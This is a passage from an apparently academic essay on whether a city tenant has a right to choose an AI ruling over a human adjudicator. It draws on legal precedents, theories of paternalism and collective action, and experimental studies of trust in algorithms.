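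Coglianese adds that many people may want automated government, especially if officials give their cases little attention or keep them waiting for years. Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?* (2022), found that consumers preferred algorithmic decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios. Coglianese cites eBay, which offers buyers and sellers an automated way to resolve disputes. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute.

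The eBay example is close to the tenant's case, since both involve two private parties arguing about money. Its limits are that traders choose to use eBay and can leave it, and that customers may come back because a dispute ended quickly rather than fairly. Still, if people accept this procedure for a purchase, some people could probably sensibly accept it for a deposit.

A right to a better decision, however, doesn't depend on what the tenant prefers, so it isn't a right to choose. If the AI is better, every tenant should presumably have an AI ruling, even those who dread the idea. By the same reasoning, this tenant should have an adjudicator she doesn't want if the adjudicators are better. Huq and Coglianese are mainly asking which system the government should build, and one could agree with both without giving her any choice.

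Defenders of individual choice can point out that people reasonably disagree about what makes a decision better. One tenant may need her deposit back this week to pay for her next flat, and may accept a slightly higher risk of error in exchange for a faster AI decision. Another may care more about telling a person what happened. Even if the city knew the exact error rates, it would not know how much a week's delay mattered to either tenant. The argument is strongest when the AI and human procedures are similarly accurate, since speed would hardly justify offering an AI that was wrong half the time.

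The other objection is that people have never had a general right to choose who judges them. Litigants usually can't pick their judge, because each would pick the one most likely to rule in their favour. Huq notes that the American constitution protects a criminal defendant's choice of lawyer. But a lawyer, unlike a judge, is supposed to take the client's side.

The tenant can answer that she is asking for a kind of procedure, not for a particular judge she expects to favour her. Legal systems sometimes offer such choices. Some common-law countries let certain defendants choose between a jury and a judge sitting alone, and businesses often agree to arbitration instead of going to court. These options usually come with conditions, sometimes including the other side's consent. These examples show that the city could offer her an AI ruling without abandoning the usual principles of justice,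 but they don't show that she could demand one.

Litigants can commonly object to a judge who is biased against them. This exception to the general rule helps her more, because she fears prejudice.

### People who expect prejudice from human judges

To remove a biased judge, a litigant normally has to point to something the judge has said or done, or to a connection with the other side. The tenant probably can't. An adjudicator who rules against her because of how she looks may not realise he is doing it, and a single ruling about a deposit is unlikely to reveal it. If human judgment is compulsory, she has to take this risk. A resident who looks and sounds like the adjudicators faces much less risk under the same rule, and may be among the majority who voted for it.

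Some experimental evidence suggests that people do think this way. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined that they had COVID-19 symptoms and had to choose between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients had priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read about unequal rates of death or infection.

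In the first study, participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). Reading about racial disparities raised the average among Black participants from 2.02 to 3.09, and among White participants from 2.06 to 2.40. But the text they read also mentioned evidence that White doctors underdiagnose Black patients, so participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

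In the fourth study, Bigman and colleagues left that sentence out and asked participants to choose between a doctor and an algorithm. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, 32.79 per cent chose the algorithm after reading about unequal death rates, compared with 20.96 per cent of those who had not. About two-thirds of those who read about the death rates still chose the doctor. The increase was smaller among White participants, but the difference was not statistically significant, here or in the third study. The hospitals were also imaginary, and the studies support only the claim that awareness of inequality makes some people more willing to choose an algorithm, not the claim that disadvantaged groups generally prefer one.

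Later work suggests that people's preference for an algorithm depends a lot on who the human decision-maker would be. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) gave unemployed women a choice, with real incentives, between having an algorithm or a person assess their chances of employment. The women were more likely to choose the algorithm over a man than over a woman. In *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, Wu (2025) found in seven experiments with 961 participants that people favoured algorithmic decisions more when they attributed inequality to external causes.

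*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives less support to the tenant's case. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey asked Americans who should review social welfare applications, varying the race, gender and training of the reviewers. Participants generally preferred a trained Black woman to an AI system. Black participants in particular preferred a Black official, but had no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. Participants also thought AI would be more efficient than officials but less able to treat applicants equitably.

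Defenders of human judgment can therefore propose instead that the city hire adjudicators who resemble the tenants they judge. This might satisfy many people who would otherwise ask for a machine. But it would take years, and it would not guarantee the tenant an adjudicator she trusted unless the city let litigants choose adjudicators by race or sex. Allowing that choice would create problems that offering her a machine would not.

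The algorithm may be biased too. Pethig and Kroenung describe one at Austria's public employment service that predicted lower chances for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics. They worry that women may choose algorithms because of an undeserved reputation for objectivity. Coglianese replies that designers can in principle correct a machine's bias mathematically, while human bias can be very hard to root out. But designers must still choose what to correct. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives cannot all be made equal across groups at once, so a tool that looks fair on one measure will look unfair on another.

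People's support for machine decisions seems to depend on how the machines behave. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that participants of every political leaning and of all the racial and gender identities studied approved of fair algorithms and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups. The tenant is also objecting to prejudice, so she would gain little by exchanging a prejudiced adjudicator for a prejudiced system. A right to a well-calibrated machine decision would help her by letting her insist that someone first test the system on people like her.

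The argument from prejudice holds if some members of disadvantaged groups have good reason to fear human judges and a sound AI system would treat them more fairly, even if most members do not prefer AI. A city that still requires the tenant to appear before a human should at least be able to show that its adjudicators treat people like her fairly. The tribunal makes 10,000 rulings a year, so it should have enough records to check.

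## The case for a collective right with individual exemptions

The tribunal could probably keep working if one tenant took her dispute elsewhere, but it might not if thousands did. Defenders of exemptions therefore think the city may keep human judgment as its institution and require every resident to help pay for it, but must release any resident whose leaving does not threaten it.

The argument is that the city needs a reason in every case where it imposes a restriction. Suppose the city requires human hearings to keep adjudicators competent, and they would stay competent without the tenant's case. That reason then doesn't apply to her, so nothing outweighs her wish for a quicker ruling, even if that wish is modest. On this view, the city owes her an exemption unless it can show that granting one would endanger adjudicators' competence.

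Residents who value human judgment for other reasons will oppose exemptions. Someone who values the shared practice loses a little whenever anybody opts out, and someone who objects to machines ruling in the residents' name will object to the first AI ruling. The residents could answer the second objection by voting for the exemption, since AI rulings would then have their authority. But defenders of exemptions think the residents *must* grant it, so they need an argument for limiting what a group may require of a member who stays. Political philosophers have looked for such limits in the case of cultural and religious minorities.

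### Leaving a group and leaving a procedure

Parekh writes in *Varied Moral World* that liberals agree minority communities should be able to preserve their cultures but disagree about the limits. Some ask only for basic civility. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also requires that dissenting members be free to leave, and Kymlicka also wants communities to respect liberal freedoms internally.

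In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Kukathas starts from the thesis that if there are any moral rights at all, everyone has an equal right to be free. According to Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006), this thesis leads Kukathas to picture a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another. A community need not value freedom, and outsiders may not force it to become more liberal, but no authority may make anyone remain a member. In his view, the right to leave is the individual's only fundamental right.

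This gives the tenant only limited help, because Kukathas defends a right to leave a community, not a right to stay and be exempt from one of its rules. A member of a strict sect can leave but cannot insist on an exemption, and by the same reasoning the tenant may move away but must accept the adjudicators if she stays.

In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1995), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argued that minorities who stay within a minority group keep their rights against it, even though the group is itself vulnerable. The city would be in a similar position to such a group if it defended its tribunal against the national government and then refused the tenant's request.

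The city might say that it only wants to protect the tribunal and that her disappointment is a side effect. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, criticises Kymlicka for judging groups less harshly when they restrict their members unintentionally. She doubts that people's conscious intentions reflect everything that members give up for the group's survival. Defenders of exemptions should agree with Halley, because their test concerns what a refusal achieves and what the person refused loses, whatever the city intended.

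The political philosopher Susan Okin gave the best-known reply to Kukathas in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that women and girls in patriarchal groups often lack the means to leave, so the people who most need a formal right to leave benefit least from it. Fagan gives an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce, but a woman who leaves an abusive husband may lose her whole community, and her parents may not take her back because of the shame. Fagan adds that some people's identity depends so much on their community that they can hardly imagine leaving it.

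A dispute over a deposit is much less serious, but Okin's point still applies. Moving would cost the tenant more than the deposit, and her existing dispute would stay in the tribunal. She might also have nowhere better to go, because every other city might insist on human judges too. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that a right of exit depends partly on the society a person would enter.

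So for a member of a political community, a useful right to leave has to mean a right to leave the procedure. The tenant would go on voting, paying taxes and living under the same tenancy law, and only her dispute would go elsewhere. Even this right could be of little use if she had to fill in a long legal form to exercise it. Fagan warns against assuming that people who stay are satisfied, and a city that received few requests for AI rulings could not infer that its tenants trusted the human adjudicators.

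Making it easy to leave creates a different problem. Someone who quits a sect gives up its benefits along with its burdens, but the tenant would keep nearly all the benefits of human judgment, including the law that human judges develop and the people who can check the machine. The easier it is to leave, the more people will do it, and the stronger the city's reasons for attaching conditions.

### The Amish exemption from high school

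In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a small religious community could leave one public institution while remaining part of the state. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The parents believed high school would expose the children to worldly values and endanger their salvation. They taught the children farming and household work at home instead.

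The Supreme Court agreed that Wisconsin had a strong interest in education, which prepares people to take part in politics and support themselves. But it held that the state had to show "with more particularity" how exempting the Amish would damage that interest, and that it had not done so. The court considered what one or two more years of school would add for children who had already completed eight and were learning a way of life in which their community had long supported itself, and it thought the gain was speculative.

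The exemption was tolerable because the state's purpose was already largely met for the people who received it. Justice White, who agreed with the result, wrote that the case would have been very different for him if the Amish had refused all schooling. The small number of Amish children must also have made the exemption easier to accept. Justice Douglas cited a 1968 survey that found only 256 of school age in the state.

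If the city had to pass the same test, it would need to show that exempting the tenant would cause harm, and it could hardly show that from one dispute in 10,000. But two features of the case count against her.

The court protected the Amish only because their objection was religious. It contrasted them with Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time, a choice the court called "philosophical and personal". By that standard, a tenant who wants her deposit back quickly has an even weaker claim. Defenders of exemptions need not accept this preference for religion, which comes from the American constitution, but it kept the exemption small, because hardly anyone would become Amish to avoid two years of high school. An exemption for people who want faster rulings could apply to almost anyone.

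The Amish could also offer a substitute for schooling. Schools serve the public by making pupils competent, and other training that makes them competent serves much the same purpose. The tribunal has an interest in the tenant's case because its adjudicators learn from deciding it. Even a perfect AI ruling would teach them nothing, so she would have to offer them something else.

Douglas dissented in part because the parents' exemption also decided their children's future. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her parents' objection. He wanted the courts to hear the other two, who might have wished to become pianists or astronauts. His concern is close to Green's worry that an exemption protecting a minority from the state can strengthen some of its members against others. It is also a reason to let the tenant opt out only with her landlord's consent,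 and to hesitate when a father asks for a machine to grade his daughter's exam.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* is a less secure precedent in American law than it once was. LegalFly's *Case Summary Wisconsin v Yoder* describes the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Employment Division v. Smith* as narrowing it. The test is still useful to the city as a moral standard because it requires anyone who refuses an exemption to identify the harm.

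### Release from fighting but not from service

The Supreme Court was more generous to secular convictions in cases about conscientious objection to military service. Douglas recalled in his dissent that in *United States v. Seeger* (1965) the court had extended the exemption to any sincere belief that held a place in a person's life parallel to that of God. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it exempted a man whose objection rested partly on his view of world politics.

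These men didn't have to fight, but they still had obligations. American draft law allowed the authorities to assign an objector to civilian work that benefited the nation, for as long as a conscript would have served. He might spend two years as a hospital orderly.

The substitute service makes the exemption tolerable because conscripts cannot complain that the objector has left the whole burden to them, and because a man who merely dislikes the army gains little by faking a conscientious objection. The tenant could accept a similar condition, such as paying towards the training of adjudicators or sitting as a lay member in other people's hearings. Sitting in hearings would be the closer equivalent, because it would support the same capacity to judge that she had declined to use.

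But the tribunal cannot replace a missing dispute the way an army replaces an objector, by calling up someone else. If adjudicators stay competent only by hearing real cases, neither the tenant's money nor her time fully replaces the case she withheld. The city could tolerate losing a few residents' cases, but even with substitute service, the exemption would not be safe if too many residents used it.

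The tenant's claim is also less grave than the conscientious objector's, since attending a hearing before a human adjudicator is usually far less terrible than being forced to kill against one's conscience. Even serious objectors were not always exempt. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covered people who opposed all war, not those who opposed a particular one. A resident who would choose a machine except when human adjudicators were likely to favour her would have no principled objection to human judgment. A tenant who expects prejudice has a better claim, since her objection would apply to every hearing before adjudicators she had reason to distrust.

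The court in *Yoder* mentioned a tax exemption with a different condition. Congress allowed members of certain religious sects to stop paying social security taxes if their faith opposed accepting the benefits, the members agreed to waive those benefits, and the sect provided for its own dependent members. This seems fair because the members gave up the benefits along with the taxes. The tenant could waive an appeal to a human, but she would still benefit from living in a city where people can check and reverse machines' decisions, whether she wanted to or not. Asking her to contribute therefore makes more sense than asking her to renounce that benefit.

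### Protecting human agency by other means

Both precedents keep the general rule and concern who should be exempt from it. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, questions the rule itself, at least where it gives individuals a right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he examines the reasons for that right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to protect human agency by other means.

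His grounds are partly legal. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), an outline of the argument, Adams-Prassl finds that European courts and data protection authorities contradict one another even about when a decision counts as solely automated. He also argues that research on human oversight does not support a general ban, because human intervention can make matters worse. He cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn against assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

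Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in each decision. Adams-Prassl proposes to involve people at other points as well:

- Before the loop, the people whom a system will affect help to shape it.
- After the loop, they can challenge individual decisions.
- Above the loop, regular reviews examine the effects of the system as a whole.

He would keep bans for specific decisions, such as dismissing an employee.

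In the city, residents might help choose and test the AI system, the tenant could contest her ruling, and auditors could search thousands of rulings for signs of bias. This is promising for defenders of exemptions because residents could control the system without a human hearing in every case. If the residents mainly want that control, they could keep it and still let the tenant have her AI ruling.

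His evidence of inconsistent case law and unhelpful human intervention gives good reason to doubt that the right makes decisions more accurate. It gives weaker reason to think the right fails to protect dignity, since people may value being heard by a person even when the result is no better. A collective right to keep human judges could also withstand his criticism of an individual right, because its purpose need not be to improve each decision.

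Much of Adams-Prassl's work is about employers who impose automated systems on workers, and people who want a machine to decide are not his main concern. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief drawing on his team's research, warns that such systems make it harder for managers to control or even understand their own firms' decisions. Adams-Prassl regards the EU's Platform Work Directive as a good model. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, with no exception for a courier who would prefer an algorithm to decide.

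His alternatives also need people who can judge. Both the person who hears the tenant's challenge and the auditors have to know what a good ruling looks like. They might learn this from fewer cases than the tribunal hears now, but they would still need some.

### Attacks from both sides

Defenders of a binding right can argue that a right is not a right if everyone may opt out of it. If any resident may opt out for any reason, the city has reserved no decisions for human judgment. It only offers human judgment to those who want it, and might stop if too few people chose it.

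This goes a little too far. The city would still have a duty to train and pay adjudicators, and residents could hold it to that duty when money was short. But the exemption was supposed to apply only while people leaving did not threaten the institution. If thousands of residents ask to leave, the city must eventually refuse some of them, which in practice means capping the number of exemptions.

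Defenders of individual choice can object to the ceiling. Suppose the city allows 500 AI rulings a year and the tenant is the 501st person to ask. The city would refuse her only because she asked later, even though her dispute is just like the 500th person's, her landlord also agrees, and she has the same fear of prejudice.

A queue would also favour people who know the system, such as a company that lets out hundreds of flats. A lottery, which states have used to draft soldiers, would be fairer, but it would still send some tenants before the adjudicators they fear. The city could instead admit those with the best reasons. It would then have to judge people's motives, as the Supreme Court did with the Amish, and those who explained themselves well would have an advantage.

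The defenders' best reply is that when not everyone can have the same thing, equal treatment can mean an equal chance at it. People usually think about scarce places in a good school this way. The tenant can answer that AI rulings are not scarce like school places, since the machine could easily decide her case too. The city would be rationing exemptions, and she would be giving up an AI ruling to preserve something for other people.

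Wisconsin avoided this difficulty because few families wanted the exemption the Amish sought. If only a few hundred tenants a year asked for an AI ruling, the city might never have to refuse one, but if most of them asked, it would have to turn away thousands of people whose claims were as good as those it had granted.

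## Whether overriding a member's choice is paternalism

When the city refuses the tenant an AI ruling, she may well call the refusal paternalistic. Whether she is right depends on the city's reason, which might be any of these:

- An AI ruling would be worse for her.
- Her leaving would harm the other residents.
- Allowing AI rulings would defeat something that she and the other residents jointly want.

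Overriding a member's choice is paternalistic only if it is done for her own good. In his influential essay *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin limited the term to interference for reasons that refer "exclusively" to the welfare, interests or values of the person restricted.

The city will probably have several reasons, and it may prefer to cite the most respectable one. Dworkin gives the example of a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Legislators may have passed it to protect the riders, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law, reasoning that injured riders might end up supported by the public. Dworkin finds this reasoning very dubious. The city could similarly say that it is protecting its adjudicators' skills when it really thinks tenants are foolish to trust software.

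The city is refusing the tenant's request for her own good if it would grant the request on learning that the AI would treat her better than an adjudicator would. If it would still refuse, it must have another reason that it thinks sufficient.

This test is harder to apply to a council with many members. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, points out that lawmakers who vote for the same law often have different reasons. One councillor may want to save tenants from bad software, another to keep the adjudicators in practice, and a third may be loyal to a party. Grill suggests asking whether each reason for interfering with each person is paternalistic, rather than whether the law as a whole is. The rule could then be paternalistic towards a tenant whom the council wants to protect from herself, but not towards one who is glad to have it.

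A resident who would never choose an AI ruling, but votes for the ban to stop others from making what the resident sees as a mistake, is also acting paternalistically, even though the ban applies to everyone.

If the city's reason is paternalistic, the landlord has his own complaint. He too is denied the AI ruling he agreed to, although nobody is trying to protect him. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, because the restriction falls on people besides those it is meant to help, and thinks it may need a stronger justification.

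### What the city may do for her own good

Even someone who dislikes paternalism may accept a mild form of it, known as soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) reports the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, while it finds out whether their conduct is voluntary.

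The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism with an example from Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist might sometimes stop him anyway.

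The tenant might also wrongly think that a person reads every AI ruling before the tribunal issues it, or that she can appeal to an adjudicator if she loses. Or her landlord might have told her that he would renew her lease only if she agreed to use the AI. A clerk could therefore reasonably delay her request, explain the procedure and ask her, without the landlord in the room, whether she still wants the AI to decide. If she does, and her choice is voluntary, soft paternalism gives the city no reason to refuse.

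Soft paternalism supports a conversation with a clerk much better than it supports a ban. Some tenants who ask for AI rulings may be badly informed, but a ban would also stop those who know exactly what they are choosing. Grill notes that one measure can be soft paternalism towards some members of a group and hard paternalism towards others. When a short interview can distinguish informed tenants from uninformed ones, it is hard to justify treating everyone as confused.

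Dworkin would allow the city somewhat more. He argues that rational people know they are sometimes ignorant, tempted or frightened, and would agree in advance to certain restrictions as a kind of insurance. They would be most willing to insure themselves against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. Even for suicide, though, Dworkin thinks they would accept only an enforced waiting period, not an absolute prohibition. Few people would insure themselves against choosing the wrong procedure for recovering a deposit. They might more plausibly insure themselves against agreeing to let an AI system control their medical treatment.

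The tenant's lease might say that an AI will decide all her future disputes. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill generally presumed that people judge their own interests best, but he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best at some distant time. When the tenant signs the lease, she hasn't yet had a dispute or an AI ruling. The city could refuse to honour the clause and still let her choose the AI once a dispute arises. That would be paternalistic, but it would leave her with more choices than the lease does.

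### Workers who all want a shorter day

Mill's *Principles* also contains the best argument that a rule can bind people without being paternalistic. Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, because they would earn the same or nearly the same wages. Even so, they might not stop working the tenth hour on their own.

A worker who stops at nine hours while the others continue for ten will lose either his job or a tenth of his pay. Suppose nearly everyone stops at nine, and nine hours earn what ten used to. Anyone who works a tenth hour gets the old daily wage plus an extra hour's pay. Each worker therefore gains by working longer, whatever the others do. But if enough of them work the tenth hour, the gain disappears, and they all work ten hours for no more than they earned before.

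A law limiting the working day could solve the problem by assuring each worker that the others will stop too. Mill argued that such a law would let the workers act on their own view of their interests, not overrule it. He offered the case as an illustration and said he would not recommend one in the circumstances of his time.

Dworkin uses the example to show that a law can compel people partly for their own benefit without being paternalistic, though people often confuse the two. The workers already recognise the benefit and cannot secure it separately. Dworkin therefore suggests describing paternalism instead as coercing people to achieve a good that they don't recognise as good. He admits that this isn't quite accurate, since a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet usually does value his safety, but values something else more or underestimates the danger.

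Defenders of a binding right to human judgment would like to say that the tenant is in the same position as the workers. She wants a quick AI ruling for herself, but she may also want the city to have people who can judge. If everyone chose AI rulings, the city would have no such people.

Whether this describes her depends on what she wants for the city as a whole, which her request doesn't reveal.

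### Two members who make the same request

Suppose that Anna and Ben each ask for an AI ruling, which is worth $100 more to each of them than a human one because it would come sooner. If everyone chose AI, the city would lose its competent human judges. Anna would mind that as much as losing $300, and Ben as much as losing $40. Suppose also that one person's case makes no noticeable difference to the judges' skills.

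The table ranks the four possible outcomes for each of them. The amounts show how much better or worse off each would be than if humans decided every case.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| My case AI, the rest human | 1st ($100) | 1st ($100) |
| All cases human | 2nd ($0) | 3rd ($0) |
| All cases AI | 3rd (−$200) | 2nd ($60) |
| My case human, the rest AI | 4th (−$300) | 4th (−$40) |

Whatever the other residents do, Anna and Ben each gain $100 by choosing AI, so they make the same request, and a clerk who saw only their forms could not tell them apart. But if they had to choose between a city where humans decide everything and one where AI does, Anna would choose the humans and Ben the AI. A member who wants an AI ruling is like Anna if losing the human judges would harm her more than the AI ruling would benefit her, and like Ben if it would harm her less.

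People do sometimes have preferences like Anna's. In an earlier article, *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), Grill gives the example of dumping waste in a city park. Someone might like to have this option, but would much rather that nobody had it than that everybody did. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with college students, using real incentives, and found that active users of TikTok or Instagram can prefer that the platform not exist. Their reasons differ from Anna's, since people who leave a platform that everyone else uses may feel left out, whereas Anna wants an AI ruling because it is quick. The study therefore shows that such preferences occur, but not how many people have them about AI decisions.

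If everyone would otherwise choose AI, a binding rule moves Anna from her third choice to her second and saves her the equivalent of $200. The city restricts her without replacing her judgment with its own. She can support the rule and still be annoyed when it delays her deposit. Dworkin makes a similar point about a voter who thinks a tax increase is necessary to stop inflation but resents the smaller pay cheque each month.

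Still, Anna may prefer the rule without having consented to it. If she voted for it knowing that she might later want to escape it, the city has good reason to hold her to her vote. If the council adopted the rule without asking anyone, the city can say only that the rule agrees with her preferences. That answers the charge that the city is imposing someone else's idea of what is good for her, but she could still complain that she had no say.

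Anna could also object, more strongly, that the rule benefits her only if the alternative is a city without human judges. Suppose that only 50 residents would ever ask for an AI ruling and that the judges would stay competent without those cases. The rule then costs her $100 by moving her from her first choice to her second, and it does nothing to preserve human judging.

Mill wrote that if a large majority of workers kept to a nine-hour day, no harm would be done, and the best arrangement would leave the others free to work longer. He thought compulsion might be necessary only because so many would probably prefer ten hours that the shorter day would collapse. Defenders of a binding right to human judgment therefore can't use his argument without some idea of how many residents would opt out. If few would, Mill's example supports an exemption for them.

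The argument could even support compulsory AI decisions if enough people had the opposite ranking. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people negotiating in groups with AI assistance, describes a dilemma of this kind. Letting an AI negotiate in their place also benefited the people on the other side, but many participants were reluctant to give up control. Their individual choices kept the group from a better joint result. This might seem a reason to make everyone delegate, although the study also warns that delegation may weaken the social feedback that keeps cooperation going over longer periods. A negotiation is very different from a tribunal, but the example shows that Mill's reasoning supports whatever people jointly want and cannot get separately, whether that is human judgment or AI decisions.

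### When the rule serves only other people

Ben doesn't share the others' wish for human judgment, at least not enough to give up AI rulings for it. He would prefer that everyone used AI, and a binding rule leaves him with his third choice, so the city cannot tell him it is carrying out his own judgment.

It could tell him that he underestimates how much he will need human judges one day. If it bound him for that reason, it would be acting paternalistically. But it could also admit that the rule is bad for him and say that it is binding him for the sake of the residents who want human judges.

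Several philosophers have concluded that a rule is not paternalistic if most people want it for their own benefit, even though it also binds those who object. Grill calls this the "willing majority view" and finds it in work by Arneson, Dworkin and Feinberg from the 1980s. Dworkin's example was adding fluoride to drinking water. If most people want it for their own teeth, the minority who object must drink the same water, but the majority isn't trying to improve the minority's teeth. Arneson discussed laws against duelling. Many men might have wanted such a law because they would have felt bound to accept a challenge, and the law would still have been for their benefit even though a few men enjoyed duelling.

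This seems right, so Ben's charge of paternalism fails if the city is honest about its reason. But Arneson and Feinberg both allowed that a rule of this kind could still be unfair. Unfairness is the better complaint for Ben to make, because the city is making him give up something he values to provide a benefit that other people want.

Grill thinks that even this concedes too much to the majority, because it treats the minority's lost liberty as if it needed no separate justification. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* compares two imaginary armies to show that the size of a majority isn't enough to justify overriding the minority. In Sparta, 81 per cent of the warriors mildly like a proposed ban on lounging in the courtyard, while the other 19 per cent depend on their afternoons there to endure the training. In Athens, 81 per cent badly want a new courtyard where they can talk, and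 19 per cent object on principle to something that would hardly affect them. The case for overriding the minority is much better in Athens, even though the proportions are the same.

The tribunal looks like Sparta's army if most residents only vaguely prefer human judges while the dissenters expect prejudice from them. It looks more like Athens's if residents would be badly exposed to the AI's mistakes without anyone who could correct them, and Ben would only have to wait a few more weeks for his deposit. Grill also doubts that residents who support a restriction only for other people's good should count towards justifying it. On that view, the city could not justify overriding Ben by citing thousands of neighbours who wanted to save him from the AI.

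The city might reply that Ben owes his neighbours his case because withholding it harms them. They can't avoid the loss through their own choices, just as they couldn't avoid breathing polluted air. But declining to help people is different from harming them. A trainee surgeon learns from each patient, yet a patient who goes to another hospital doesn't injure the trainee. Ben's case would likewise give an adjudicator useful practice, but that doesn't obviously give the adjudicator or anyone else a claim to it. The charge of harm would be more convincing if Ben's departure made human hearings worse for those who stayed, though his own share of the damage would still be tiny.

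### What the city owes in return

Societies often make people bear burdens for the benefit of others. Ben must pay taxes for schools he doesn't use, and few people would call those taxes paternalistic merely because he would rather keep the money. If the city may make him help pay for human judges, perhaps it may also make him appear before one.

But taxes usually spread the cost widely and often take more from people who have more. The duty to have a human hearing falls only on people with disputes, and it is heaviest for those who most want an AI ruling. A tenant waiting for her deposit may also be poorer than many of the residents who benefit. If the city needs to keep its judges in practice for the public's benefit, it is strange to put that burden mainly on people who are already in trouble.

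Jury service is a closer comparison because it takes a person's time and attendance as well as money. But the burden is usually spread more evenly, since courts choose jurors at random and excuse people for whom serving would be a serious hardship. Jurors also often receive some payment. A juror decides someone else's case, whereas Ben must risk his own money, which he could lose if the adjudicator makes a mistake that the AI would have avoided.

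These comparisons suggest that the city may impose the burden but should try to spread and reduce it. It could pay Ben $60 in compensation, since in the example he is that much worse off when humans decide all cases than when AI does. An exemption for him alone would make him $100 better off, but he has a weaker claim to that amount, because part of it comes from having human judges who stay in practice by deciding other people's cases. If the residents who want human judges would not pay even $60, one might doubt how much they want them.

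If the city compensated people who preferred all-AI, Anna would have a reason to claim that she did too. The city might do better to hear everyone's case sooner. Ben wants the AI only because it is quick, so a human hearing next week would remove most of his complaint without anyone having to examine his motives. An earlier hearing would do little for a tenant who expects prejudice. The city owes her fair adjudicators, and paying her to endure unfair ones would not be an acceptable substitute.

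Dworkin proposed two safeguards for paternalistic laws that would also help Ben. The authorities must bear a heavy burden of proof about the harm they want to prevent, and they must use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense. Ben has at least as strong a claim to these safeguards as someone the city restricts for his own good. Dworkin observed, in discussing impure paternalism, that people who lose liberty for another person's benefit do not even have "the solace" of its being in their own interest. So if the city could keep its adjudicators competent by paying them to practise on old disputes, it should do that before requiring Ben to bring them his own.

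## What experiments show about trust in human and algorithmic decisions

The city can grant requests for AI rulings and keep its adjudicators in practice if few tenants would choose them, but it may have to start refusing people if most would. Nobody seems to have tested this by offering real tenants the choice, but psychologists, economists and lawyers have spent more than a decade testing how people react to human and algorithmic judgments. Their results often look contradictory, partly because the experiments put people in different positions. A manager who can ignore a program's forecast may feel differently about algorithms than a voter thinking about strangers' bail hearings or an applicant waiting to hear about a job.

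### Aversion and appreciation

The phrase "algorithm aversion" became common after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used it in the title of a 2015 article. They found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They considered this reaction an error, because an algorithm that sometimes fails can still fail less often than the person who takes over from it.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) summarises a 2018 follow-up by the same three researchers. People were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could not adjust them enough to improve them much. They seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, even if it was slight.

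In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People followed the same advice more closely when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Suppose you guess that a stranger weighs 70 kilograms and then hear an estimate of 80. You might change your answer to 75 if you think another person made the estimate, but to 77 if you think an algorithm did.

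The two findings are compatible, since someone might trust a forecasting program until it makes a bad forecast and then stop using it. But both concern people who use an algorithm's advice and are free to ignore it, while the tenant is bound by a ruling. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) note in *Ruled by robots* that evidence about the preferences of decision subjects like her is only starting to emerge.

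### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate experiments, came out in 2025. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people, covering two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. The average was Cohen's *d* of −0.21. For a single experiment that compares AI with a human, the formula is:

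*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses vary. Dividing by it lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales. A negative result means people responded less favourably to AI.

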